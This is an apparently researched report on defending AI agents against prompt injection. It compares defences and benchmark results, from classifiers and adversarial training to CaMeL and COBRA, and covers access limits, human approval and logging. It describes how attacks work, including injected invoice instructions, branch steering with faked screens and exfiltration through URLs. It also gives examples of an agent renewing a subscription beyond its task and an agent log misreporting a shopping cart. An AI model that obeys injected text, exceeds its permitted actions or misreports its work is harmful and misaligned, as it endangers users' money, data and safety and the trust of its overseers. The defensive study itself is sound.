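Results from different studies are hard to compare, but INFUSE tests several defences on similar cases. Nguyen and colleagues used five models, 20 attacks and up to ten jobs, chosen because agents were especially vulnerable on them. As a result, attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time without defences, about three times the average for the whole benchmark.

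| Defence | How it works | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.2% |
| Instructional hardening | Brackets the user's task, tells the model to follow nothing else and repeats this after every step | 14.3% |
| Delimiters | Labels each piece of retrieved text by source and adds a reminder | 25.7% |
| Paraphrasing | Has a model rewrite retrieved text as neutral information | 41.9% |
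| Qwen Guard | Blocks text that a chat-safety classifier flags | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard | Blocks text that a chat-safety classifier flags | 44.0% |

Vendors and developers often recommend Qwen Guard and Llama Guard, which are classifiers for chatbots, as ready-made filters. These classifiers were trained to recognise harmful conversation, but an injection in a software project may be an instruction to make a routine change, such as lowering a version number in a settings file. Such an instruction sounds harmless even if the older version has a known security flaw. Nguyen and colleagues limit this finding to the configuration they tested, but a filter's record with chatbots is poor evidence of how well it protects an agent.

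Instructional hardening needs few resources and did much better, though its effect on usefulness varied widely between models. It raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's job completion rate by 42.4 percentage points but lowered Gemma 3 12B's by 16.9 points. Delimiters lowered Gemma's rate by 18.3 points. Paraphrasing increased attack success on two of the five models.

For four of the models, the researchers tested hardening, delimiters and paraphrasing on only seven of the ten jobs, so the rows in the comparison do not cover the same cases. The 14.3% rate on difficult cases is a large improvement, but it applies only to INFUSE's fixed attacks.

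### Can injection be eliminated?

David C doubts that developers can ever eliminate prompt injection. He sees ranking, marking and detection as attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks, and he advises buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" injection. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, he argues, the system may not be a suitable use for a language model. Nasr and colleagues gave his view some support in 2025 by showing that adaptive attacks defeat many published defences.

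Developers usually claim only that these defenses can make attacks less likely to succeed. The Frontier Model Forum says this of classifiers and similar controls, and doubts that strict limits on an agent can by themselves balance security and usefulness. On this view, lowering the success rate is useful because an attacker must spend more effort for each success.

Both positions can be right, since David C's concern is whether a working attack exists and the Forum's is how hard it is to carry out. No test result can refute David C, but a different kind of model might. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies* describes designs that mark the source of every token with a signal inside the model, where an email's author could not forge it. However, the model would still have to learn from examples how to use the signal, and so far this kind of learning has made the intended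 behavior more likely without guaranteeing it.

### What does a low rate buy?

The fixed attacks in He and colleagues' study are a reasonable stand-in for those of a casual attacker, who sends a stock injection to many agents without adapting it. Against Qwen3-4B, they succeeded in 33.3% of cases before PIPETTE training and 0.48% afterwards. A firm that received one such message a month could expect a hijack every three months with the original agent and about once in 17 years with the trained one.

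The lower rate is less certain to discourage the attacker. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the attack is profitable only when a success is worth more than c/p. The training raises this threshold about 70-fold, but if an email costs one cent to send, that is a rise from only three cents to about two dollars. Sending 10,000 messages to similar agents would still produce about 48 hijacks. The developers' argument therefore holds for the individual firm but is weaker for everyone together as long as attempts are nearly free.

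A persistent attacker picks one target and keeps revising the attack. The next table compares fixed attacks with the stronger of the two adaptive searches, which had up to 248 tries at each of the 40 tasks.

| Model and training | Success of fixed attacks | Tasks hijacked by adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.5% | 7 of 40 | 39 of 97 |
| with Meta-SecAlign | 0.8% | 5 of 40 | 29 of 97 |
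| with PIPETTE | 0.4% | 1 of 40 | 40 of 97 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 17.7% | 28 of 40 | 91 of 97 |
| with SecOPD | 0.5% | 12 of 40 | 82 of 97 |
| with PIPETTE | 0.5% | 2 of 40 | 90 of 97 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, trained by OpenAI to rank instructions | 47.3% | 37 of 40 | 49 of 97 |
| with PIPETTE | 2.2% | 4 of 40 | 48 of 97 |

Fixed attacks on Qwen3.6 27B succeed only about 0.5% of the time against both SecOPD, another form of adversarial training, and PIPETTE. But the persistent attacker hijacked 12 tasks when the model was defended by SecOPD and two when it was defended by PIPETTE. On Llama, Meta-SecAlign stopped nearly all the fixed attacks but protected only two of the seven tasks that the adaptive search had hijacked without it. A low success rate for known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will hold up against someone who keeps trying. The GPT-OSS result also shows that a model trained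 to rank instructions can still be very easy to hijack.

These tests favored the attacker in two ways. The 40 tasks were known weak spots, and the attacker could see everything the agent did after each try. But a small model with 4 billion parameters wrote the attacks, and He and colleagues acknowledge that a larger attack budget might raise the success rates. No independent group has yet replicated their evaluation of PIPETTE.

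Even PIPETTE's two failures out of 40 matter to a deployer, because an attacker needs only one task that leads to the money or the data. The training leaves the attacker fewer options and a longer search. David C expects that attackers will have to refine their attempts, which gives a deployer a chance to notice the failed ones. But an attacker who can buy the same product can refine the attack on a private copy, so the first message the deployer receives may work.

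## Can limits on access and separated designs contain a hijacked agent?

Training and filters both let some attacks through, so a careful deployer assumes that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions. How much the attacker gains depends on controls outside the model. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends judging an agent by its "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing it can do before an independent decision is required. For the mail-sorting agent, that might be sending a confidential contract to a stranger. If the mail server holds every message to a new address until the worker releases it, a hijacked agent can send the contract only to her existing contacts without her approval, which is worth much less to most attackers.

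### Limits on what an agent can reach

The usual limits are deterministic controls, so no text in an email can change them. Each one bounds a different kind of harm.

| Control | What it limits | What a hijacked agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The data and functions within reach | Misuse whatever the task requires |
| Short-lived credentials | How long a stolen credential works | Act while the credential is valid |
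| Sandbox | Damage to the computer and neighbouring systems | Misuse tools that reach outside the sandbox |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | Where stolen data can go | Use an approved destination, or corrupt data in place |
| Transaction cap | The money lost in one payment or period | Pay the wrong party up to the cap |
| Reversible actions | How long damage to records lasts | Disclose information, which nobody can take back |

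Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to ordinary software because the agent chooses its own steps. In one of OpenAI's examples, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The payment may pass a check because the vendor and amount are acceptable, but the renewal would commit the company to a contract nobody asked for. No attacker is involved in this example, but an injected sentence could have the same result.

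OpenAI recommends tying access to the task. The runtime receives a token that records who asked for the work and why. It exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each limited to one action on one system. Renewing a subscription would require a new grant. Permissions can also grow unnoticed, for example when an update lets a read-only tool write, so OpenAI advises blocking new functions until the tool's owner has reviewed them.

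Short-lived credentials would reduce the value of a stolen login token like the one Forever's researchers obtained from Claude Code, but they do little against a hijack that takes a few seconds. In an emergency, the deployer has to stop the agent and withdraw its credentials separately, because ending a task may leave a token valid in another service, and withdrawing the token does not stop work already under way.

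A sandbox protects the computer the agent runs on, but the runtime does not automatically provide one. OpenAI describes a coding agent fixing a bug that finds instructions in the project to install unapproved software and disable a security test. Rules in the code repository block both changes, and the agent can propose a fix but cannot deploy it. The attack then wastes some time and perhaps produces a bad proposal.

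The Frontier Model Forum describes a limit on outgoing traffic that stops agents from automatically opening web addresses that are not already publicly indexed. This would block attacks like ShadowLeak, which put the stolen data in the address itself. A list of approved sites is simpler but leaves a large gap. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) tested site limits on a benchmark of attacks on web agents. Site limits blocked all five attacks that tried to reach another site but none of the 14 that misused the site where the agent was already working. In one of the 14, the user wanted to comment on a software project, and the injection tried to add an access key to a different project. Adding a list of the operations each task needed blocked all 19 attacks.

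A cap on single payments does not limit the total loss. With a cap of c per payment, n payments a day and t days before anyone notices, an attacker can take up to

c × n × t

With a limit of €500 per payment, a hijacked agent that made 200 payments a day for three days could still spend €300,000. A daily limit of €2,000 would reduce the loss over those three days to €6,000. OpenAI advises placing such limits as close as possible to the effect, so the payment system should enforce them. If the agent were merely instructed to stay under €500, the injection that hijacked it could also override that instruction.

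Making actions reversible lets people correct altered records if they notice the error while the old version still exists, but it doesn't help with disclosed information. OpenAI points out that when an agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies, even if a human approves each reply, the agent has still read sensitive files, and their contents may leak by another permitted route.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

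Some permissions are dangerous mainly in combination. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) argued that an attacker can easily steal data from any agent that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. He listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such thefts since 2023. The vendors usually responded by blocking the agent's way of sending data out. But users can recreate the combination by connecting tools from different vendors, and then no single vendor can fix it. Willison doubts that filters are an adequate alternative, because he considers catching 95% of attacks "very much a failing grade" in web security.

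Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally

"Changing state" means altering something such as a record or setting, so Meta's version covers more than theft. In one of Meta's examples, a travel assistant that reads the web and holds a customer's private details must ask for confirmation before every booking or payment. In another, a research assistant can browse and fill in forms freely but runs in a sandbox without the user's logins. In a third, a coding agent that changes internal systems receives text only from authors the company trusts. An agent may also change configuration during a session. For example,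 it can browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files. If a task needs all three properties at once, Meta requires human approval or another reliable check.

But useful agents often need all three properties. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar writes that agents already deployed in companies often have all three. The mail-sorting agent does too, and removing any of them would stop it from doing part of the worker's job.

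An agent can also cause harm without sending anything out. Suppose a clinic's agent files incoming letters and updates patients' records but cannot communicate externally. An instruction injected into a letter makes the agent delete an allergy from a patient's record. The agent does not meet all three conditions of Willison's trifecta, and no data leaks, but the next prescription could injure the patient. Meta's rule covers this case because the records are sensitive and the agent can alter them.

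The rule gives a less clear answer for an agent that updates the clinic's public list of emergency opening hours. The list contains nothing private, so a deployer might not count the website as a sensitive system. The agent would then have only two of the properties, and the rule would allow it to work unsupervised. An injected email could still make it post false hours, and a patient could arrive to find the clinic closed. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) makes the general objection that an agent that reads untrusted input and can change state can do harm even without access to private data. Willison concedes that an exception for this pair would undermine the rule's simplicity. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and does not claim that it is sufficient. For high-stakes uses, a deployer needs to classify systems by the harm a false entry could do as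 well as by the secrets they hold.

### CaMeL and the altered invoice

Separated designs are meant to let an agent keep all three properties while preventing untrusted text from determining its actions. In 2023, Willison proposed having one language model plan the work without ever reading untrusted content, and a second, quarantined model read that content without access to tools. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds conventional software that tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces rules about its use. Willison welcomed it as a break from two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

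Suppose the office worker asks her agent to pay this month's invoice from the company's printer, and an attacker has altered the invoice to ask for payment to a new account. A system like CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

1. The planning model receives only the worker's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and the account number, and makes the payment.
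2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it reaches the invoice, it calls the quarantined model, which returns an amount and an account number. If the invoice also contains an instruction to forward the company's contracts, nothing happens, because the program has no such step.
3. The interpreter records that both values came from an email. This label stays with each value as the program uses it.
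4. Before the payment, the interpreter checks a policy. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, describe the one that CaMeL uses for a money transfer tool in AgentDojo. The recipient must come only from the user, and the recipient must be allowed to see everything else in the payment order. The new account number came from an email, so the interpreter refuses to pay.

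The refusal does not depend on anyone recognising the attack, because the account number carries the wrong label even if the injection completely deceives the quarantined model. This is why the Frontier Model Forum describes CaMeL's guarantees as deterministic, unlike those of a filter.

The same policy would block a legitimate invoice, because its account number comes from an email too. Xiang and colleagues give the similar example of a user who asks an agent to pay the bill sent from a particular email address. A company could solve this by having the program take account numbers from the company's supplier list and compare amounts with its purchase orders.

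| What the invoice contains | CaMeL's policy for AgentDojo | With a supplier list and purchase orders |
|---|---|---|
| Correct details | Blocked unless the user supplies the account | Paid |
| The attacker's account number | Blocked | Paid to the supplier's real account |
| An instruction to forward contracts | No effect | No effect |
| An inflated amount | Paid if the user supplies the account | Blocked if it exceeds the order |

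In an example from Xiang and colleagues, a user asks the agent to pay Joe back for a bouquet of flowers. The agent looks up the price on the web, and an injected page makes it pay Joe too much. The policy allows the inflated amount because it restricts only the recipient. The supplier list is also vulnerable, because somebody has to update it if the printer really does change banks, and a fraudster can write to that person instead of the agent.

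CaMeL was designed for tools with clear functions, such as sending an email or creating a calendar event. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call it effective on benchmarks like AgentDojo, where its plans averaged only 4.9 tool calls. But Xiang and colleagues point out that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or permissions partway through. Good results on AgentDojo are therefore weak evidence of how well a fixed plan would handle less predictable work.

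### Agents that operate a screen

A click may open a menu or confirm a bank transfer, depending on what is under the pointer. An agent that operates a screen normally looks at it before every step, but CaMeL's planning model must not. Foerster and colleagues therefore have the planning model write a program with branches for the situations it predicts, such as a cookie notice covering the page. During the task, the quarantined model describes the screen and the interpreter selects the matching branch. These plans averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 3.7 branches in AgentDojo.

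Foerster and colleagues report that the design retained up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, when allowed five attempts at each task. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the separation, the separated version completed 62 within five attempts but only 31 (28%) on the first. Benchmark scoring shows afterwards which attempt succeeded, but in real work people may not know which one was right, and repeating a task could mean making the same payment twice.

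The separation is meant to ensure that the agent takes only the actions in its plan, a property called control flow integrity. It does not ensure that the agent chooses the right branch of that plan. In an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, the attacker falsifies what appears on the screen so that the interpreter follows a harmful path already in the plan. For example, an advertisement can imitate a cookie notice and lead the agent to the attacker's site. The researchers tried checking the screen against the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm what the first had seen, but their attacks got past both checks.

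Zingrillo and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the earlier study, measured how serious this gap is. They built a benchmark of 101 tasks, from bank transfers to medication dose changes, and a system called COBRA that adds limits to every branch. Before the agent sees the screen, the planning model specifies which sites, operations and values each branch may use. Software at the network connection then checks each outgoing request against those limits. The table gives attack success rates for four of the nine attack groups and for the whole benchmark.

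| What the attack tried to change | Ordinary agent | Plain separated design | COBRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value in a permitted action | 96% | 96% | 0% |
| The destination of an action | 92% | 88% | 0% |
| The source of a critical value | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| The plan, by adding an action | 89% | 89% | 0% |
| All nine groups | 94.4% | 89.5% | 0% |

COBRA faced 199 attack cases, and the other two agents faced the 74 they could run. Separation alone made almost no difference to these attacks. The 89% rate for added actions is surprising because a fixed plan should have prevented them. One possible explanation is that a planned click can trigger an unplanned request when an attacker controls what is under the pointer.

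COBRA's perfect score warrants some caution. The researchers designed both the system and the benchmark, and counted an attack as successful only if the harmful action violated the limits then in force. The test therefore provides little evidence about harm that overly loose limits would permit. The attacker also knew how COBRA worked but could not see the plan or adapt to it. Ilia Shumailov, a co-author of both studies, works for the AI Sequrity Company, so he may have a commercial interest in the approach.

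On tasks without attacks, COBRA kept 97% of the plain separated design's performance and wrongly blocked an action in four of 138 cases. The drop from an ordinary agent's performance was much larger. On 361 other computer tasks, with up to five attempts at each, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 184 as an ordinary agent and 140 when it filled both roles in COBRA, about a quarter fewer. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 fell from 152 to 92. The small model UI-TARS completed 85 tasks alone and 133 with GPT-5 as its planner inside COBRA, but the gain came from adding a much stronger model.

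### When the plan has to change

Xiang and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, published their position paper in March 2026. They distinguish a plan, which describes how an agent may complete a task, from a policy, which determines what it is allowed to do. Each step combines an action a with its inputs I and outputs O. In slightly simplified notation,

e = (a, I, O) and p = (e₁, …, e_T)

where p is the plan. The policy π assigns each step a value, and the agent may carry out a step only if π(e) = 1. CaMeL fixes p before the agent reads any outside data. Xiang and colleagues argue that general-purpose agents often have to revise both p and π during the task.

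In one of their examples, an agent must plot last week's sales from a billing service that has moved to a new address and returns an error. With a fixed plan, the agent may repeat the failed request indefinitely. A planner could add a branch for this error, but it could not anticipate the errors facing an agent that repairs software, because each repair determines what fails next. The policy must also change if the cause of a crash is in a log file that nobody thought to include. But once error messages and logs can influence the plan, an attacker who can write to them can influence it too.

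Simple rules can keep an agent inside a folder, but they cannot always distinguish a legitimate change from a malicious one. For example, a rule cannot establish whether a new web address is a genuine replacement for the old one. Xiang and colleagues conclude that some of these decisions need a language model, even though the model is itself vulnerable to injection. They propose giving it a structured description of the change, without the raw web page or email, and limiting it to judging whether the task justifies that change.

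They also suggest having a model write a small program at each step to check what a tool returns. If the user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the program might accept only a number from the correct cell of the correct table on the page. Another proposal is to train the agent's model to repeat every instruction it intends to follow, so that software can trace the words to their source. The system could then block instructions from outside, or ask the user about them if the agent, like the mail sorter, needs to follow some.

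Xiang and colleagues accept that a design which relies on a model's judgement cannot offer a complete formal guarantee. They aim to stop easy attacks and make successful ones take more effort. They give examples but no measurements, so it is uncertain how much harder restricting the model would make an attack. Their disagreement with CaMeL's approach matters less for routine work. Paying invoices involves nearly the same steps every month, so a company can write a fixed plan and a precise policy for it, which would be difficult for a task like repairing an unfamiliar program.

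A person has to make the decision when the user's wishes are unclear. If someone asks for a summary of "urgent" emails, even a perfect model cannot determine whether that means messages with a deadline or messages with a particular label. A person may also have to make the decision when a step looks useful but conflicts with security. For example, following a bug report's instructions for reproducing a fault might run a stranger's code on the developer's computer. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking for these decisions at the start of a task where possible, to avoid frequent interruptions.

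### Where the guarantee stops

A guarantee like CaMeL's protects the user only if the policy sets the right limits, the labels are correct, and software can tell the harmful action from permitted ones. The policy in the payment to Joe fails the first condition because it omits a value that matters.

Labels can be wrong because the agent misreads its surroundings. When a shop's checkout request contains only item numbers, COBRA must read the total price from the screen. Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge that COBRA may not reliably distinguish the shop's price from a similar figure in an advertisement or a customer review. A source the deployer trusts may also contain false data. If an earlier hijack changed the supplier list, the interpreter would label the attacker's account number as trusted and send the payment to that account.

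Some harmful actions look identical to permitted ones. Zingrillo and colleagues tested COBRA on 1,223 tool poisoning cases from another benchmark. It blocked the 1,210 in which the attack changed the tool or the values sent to it. In the other 13, the agent sent the right request to the right tool, but the tool's server secretly did something else. No check on the request could have detected this. Similarly, a rule that allows a comment on a web page allows an offensive comment as well as a polite one. COBRA's network checks also miss actions that use other channels, such as an email program's own connection or a direct change to a file.

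An attacker may not need the agent to do anything unusual. Suppose a doctor asks for a summary of a referral letter, and the letter falsely states that the patient takes no blood thinners. The agent is supposed to read and summarize the letter, so every action follows the plan and complies with the policy. Meta classes misinformation in an agent's answer as a lower-consequence outcome of prompt injection, but this misinformation would be serious if the doctor relied on it. A label showing that the statement came from the letter might prompt the doctor to check it, but could not correct the error.

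### Evidence of use

Some products already include simple limits on agents' access. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers offer a "logged out" mode, in which an agent works without the user's credentials, and let users grant one-time access to sensitive information. Deployers may not use these options, however, and most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues reviewed had no documented isolation. OpenAI's guide contains recommendations for its customers but no evidence that they have followed them.

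Foerster, Zingrillo and their colleagues got their results on benchmarks, which do not show how separated designs perform in an organisation's daily work. COBRA's narrower limits also depend on an accurate list of what each website can do. Zingrillo and colleagues generated these lists automatically, and without human correction the lists contained every necessary operation for 18 of 25 web tasks. Website owners could publish better lists, but some earn money from human visitors and may not want to help agents. A company can more easily list the operations of its own payment or records system, because it already knows them.

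Even a well-designed system sometimes has to rely on its user for a missing fact. If neither the original request nor an approved source supplies an account number, COBRA asks the user for it and treats the answer as trusted. A worker who copies the number from the altered invoice will authorise a payment that the software would otherwise have blocked.

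## Can human approval and monitoring catch the rest?

Since technical safeguards let some attacks through, deployers usually add human oversight. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) describes the most common arrangement, in which the agent pauses before a consequential action and asks someone to approve it. A person can also approve the agent's plan, watch it work or check the results. Magentic-UI, a browser agent from Microsoft Research, supports all four. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) uses it to study how well people find an agent's errors.

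| Point of intervention | What the person sees | Time available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | The steps the agent intends to take | As long as the person likes | The agent has not yet read the text that may hijack it |
| Approving one action | The next step, sometimes with the exact recipient, amount or file | The agent waits, but people often decide in seconds | Earlier steps that make the action harmful may be missing |
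| Watching a run | The agent's commentary and its screen | Until the next click | The screen changes quickly |
| Reviewing afterwards | The result and a record of the steps | Hours or days | The action has already happened |

Approving a plan protects against hijacking only if software then holds the agent to the approved steps, as CaMeL does.

Human monitoring has mixed results. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) compared how 22 people did on manipulative websites when they worked alone and when they oversaw recordings of OpenAI's Operator. The sites used tricks such as preselected boxes, but no prompt injections. The paper reports that people fell for fewer tricks as overseers in 14 of 16 tasks, but its figures show that they did better in ten, the same in four and worse in two. Overseers often avoided a trick without noticing it, because they stopped the task when the agent did something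 unexpected. Eight of them said they switched between the agent's written plan and its screen, and often missed actions as a result.

If people check an agent's work only at the end, they may find that an early error has spoiled everything after it. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) tested checkpoints during the task with 48 people. 81% of them preferred checkpoints to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time with checkpoints. The agents in this study made ordinary mistakes, so the result provides little evidence about attacks.

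### What a useful approval needs

Human approval can stop an attack only if the approver can notice the attack and is free to refuse. The approver needs information that does not come from the agent, enough knowledge to judge it, time to review it, authority to say no, and few enough requests to give each one some attention.

Suppose the office worker's agent has read the altered invoice from the company's printing firm and asks her to approve the payment. The screen shows only the agent's summary: the printing firm's March invoice, €4,180, matches the order. The summary is accurate but leaves out the account number, which belongs to the attacker, and she would not recognise the right number anyway. She has the competence, time and authority to refuse, but she knows the firm and expected the bill, so she has no reason to refuse and approves the payment.

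In a better version, the payment system produces the screen by comparing the account number in the payment order with the supplier list, which the agent cannot change. The screen now shows that the order would pay an account ending in 7731, which the company has never paid, and that the printer's account on file ends in 2098. She rejects the payment and phones the printer, using the number in the supplier list because the one on the invoice may also be the attacker's. The software could have blocked the payment without her, but it could not have found out whether the printer had changed banks.

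The payment system must also carry out exactly the order she saw. Hossain and colleagues recommend a new check if any detail changes after the review.

Checking the recipient does not help when the harm comes from earlier steps. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. A prompt injection in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the approver can recognise the problem only by learning how the agent made the file.

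The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
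| The user's restriction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The log and the combined statement came from software that recorded the agent's actions, without relying on the agent's own account. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last step, which only reorganised that information, may have had no effect, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. They would probably be less alert at work, where nearly all requests are legitimate.

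### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention to them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of this coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests, each for a single action. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier figure of 93%. A high rate does not prove carelessness, since most of the requests are probably for safe commands. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they do object when they have something substantial to judge.

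Many users avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give the agent more freedom.

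Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the test measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier, which reviews actions in the product's "auto mode", blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

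The overlap between the two matters most to a deployer who wants people to catch what software misses. The classifier let 116 commands through, and the testers stopped six of them (about 5%). Adding their review to the classifier would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%. People who saw only a few doubtful requests might do better, because they would be less tired of reviewing them.

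The testers worked in a test environment, with none of their own code at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the comparison, since it was making auto mode the default. Its data from real use also favor auto mode, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions flagged by its safety system, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users had chosen the mode themselves, and a model graded the harm.

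### Do people notice a hijacked agent?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested this more directly. They gave 303 people everyday and professional tasks to complete with agents that the researchers had compromised, for example through a hidden note in a CV. The researchers then asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted "unsure" as noticing. Participants noticed 8.6% of the attacks with a single notice at the start, 20.0% with a constant reminder, and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the work. They noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in a medical task, which they considered the most serious.

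Expertise did not help in this study. With the single notice, technical specialists spotted 6.8% of attacks and other participants 9.6%, a gap that may be due to chance. In another study, expertise did seem to help people find ordinary programming errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced a defect the automatic checks did not reveal. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of these defects and beginners 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. Expertise may help people see that a result is wrong without helping them see that somebody has manipulated the agent.

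Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study resolved 28 of 71 hidden defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. A visible failure made them more careful, but apparently not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task without a defect came in between.

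A clearer record of an agent's work can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed such a record and tested it on 12 employees of a technology company. The employees judged 77% of results correctly with the new record and 73% with the ordinary one, which is not a meaningful difference in so small a group. But when they wrongly accepted a result, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new record and 3.6 with the ordinary one.

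Each of these experiments covered a single session. The evidence on supervising a reliable system for months comes from older research on automation, which Dissanayake and colleagues summarise. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the practice they need to step in. Later researchers found that people monitor reliable systems less and defer to their recommendations. People probably respond the same way to an agent that is almost always right, but nobody has yet shown how strongly this affects staff in a bank or a hospital.

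### Logs and alarms

A log lets someone discover a hijack afterwards and work out what the agent did. An agent's log should record the text the agent read and where it came from, every tool call with its exact values, the credentials used, every write to memory, and every approval along with what the approver saw. It should also record actions that safeguards blocked, since these may be the first sign of an attack.

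NIST, the US National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published guidance in October 2026 that also covers refused actions. According to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, the guidance calls for reliable timestamps and protection against tampering. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* reports that the agent must not be able to touch the logs or the monitoring tools.

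The log of the system that receives an action is better evidence than the agent's account. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, an agent's log listed three items as added to a shopping cart. The participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. No attacker was involved. After a hijack, the agent's account may be whatever the injection made it write, and most attacks in the March 2026 competition counted only if they stayed hidden from the user. A bank's log records the payment order the bank received, and text in an email can't alter that record.

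Even an accurate log of a hijacked agent's actions may look normal, because the agent uses valid credentials. Conventional monitoring looks for signs such as malicious software or a login from an unusual place, and a hijack may produce neither. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a NIST workshop in May 2026 identified this problem.

Anomaly detection compares each action with the agent's usual behavior and raises an alarm when they differ greatly. It can catch an agent that normally sends ten emails an hour and suddenly sends 300, but a single payment of an ordinary amount doesn't stand out. Making the detector more sensitive produces more false alarms. Lebanon24 cites research by the security company BeyondTrust in which coding agents requested about 1.28 million commands in four weeks, or nearly 46,000 a day. If a detector wrongly flagged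 1% of these, it would raise about 460 false alarms a day. If ten commands a day were malicious and the detector caught nine, only about one alarm in 50 would be real. The staff who check the alarms would soon get used to dismissing them, much as users get used to approving requests and approve 97% of them.

Narrower rules, such as an alarm for any payment to an account not on the supplier list, can avoid much of this. Hossain and colleagues' software tracks which sources an agent used to make each file, so it can flag a file that contains forbidden data. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations in their own benchmark. When the software also blocked the actions it flagged or could not assess, one agent's rate of harmful effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

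### After a hijack

The October guidance is mainly for organisations that train and evaluate advanced agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the guidance covers significant actions nobody instructed, and that it treats actions caused by prompt injection as instructed. A hijacking therefore falls outside the guidance's definition of a "control incident", but most of the recommended steps are just as useful after a hijacking.

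Suppose the mail agent reads a malicious message at 9:00. Within a minute it forwards two contracts to a stranger, pays a false invoice, and records in its memory that the attacker's account number belongs to the printer. An alarm reaches a technician at 9:20.

She first stops the agent and any other agents working for it. Isolating one computer may not be enough, ExecutiveGov notes, because an agent can act through several connected services. She then disables every credential the agent could have used. She may need outside help, since only a key's issuer can revoke it. In October 2026, according to Lebanon24, a leak at the coding service OpenCode exposed some customers' keys for other companies' models. Customers reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night.

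The technician next has to find what the attack left in the agent's memory. If the system records where each memory came from, she can delete everything that came from the message. If it doesn't, she has to restore a copy from before 9:00 and lose any legitimate notes the agent made since. Restoring a copy works only if she knows when the contamination began. Before restarting the agent, she should check that the logs, monitors and shutdown mechanisms work. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the guidance recommends this check.

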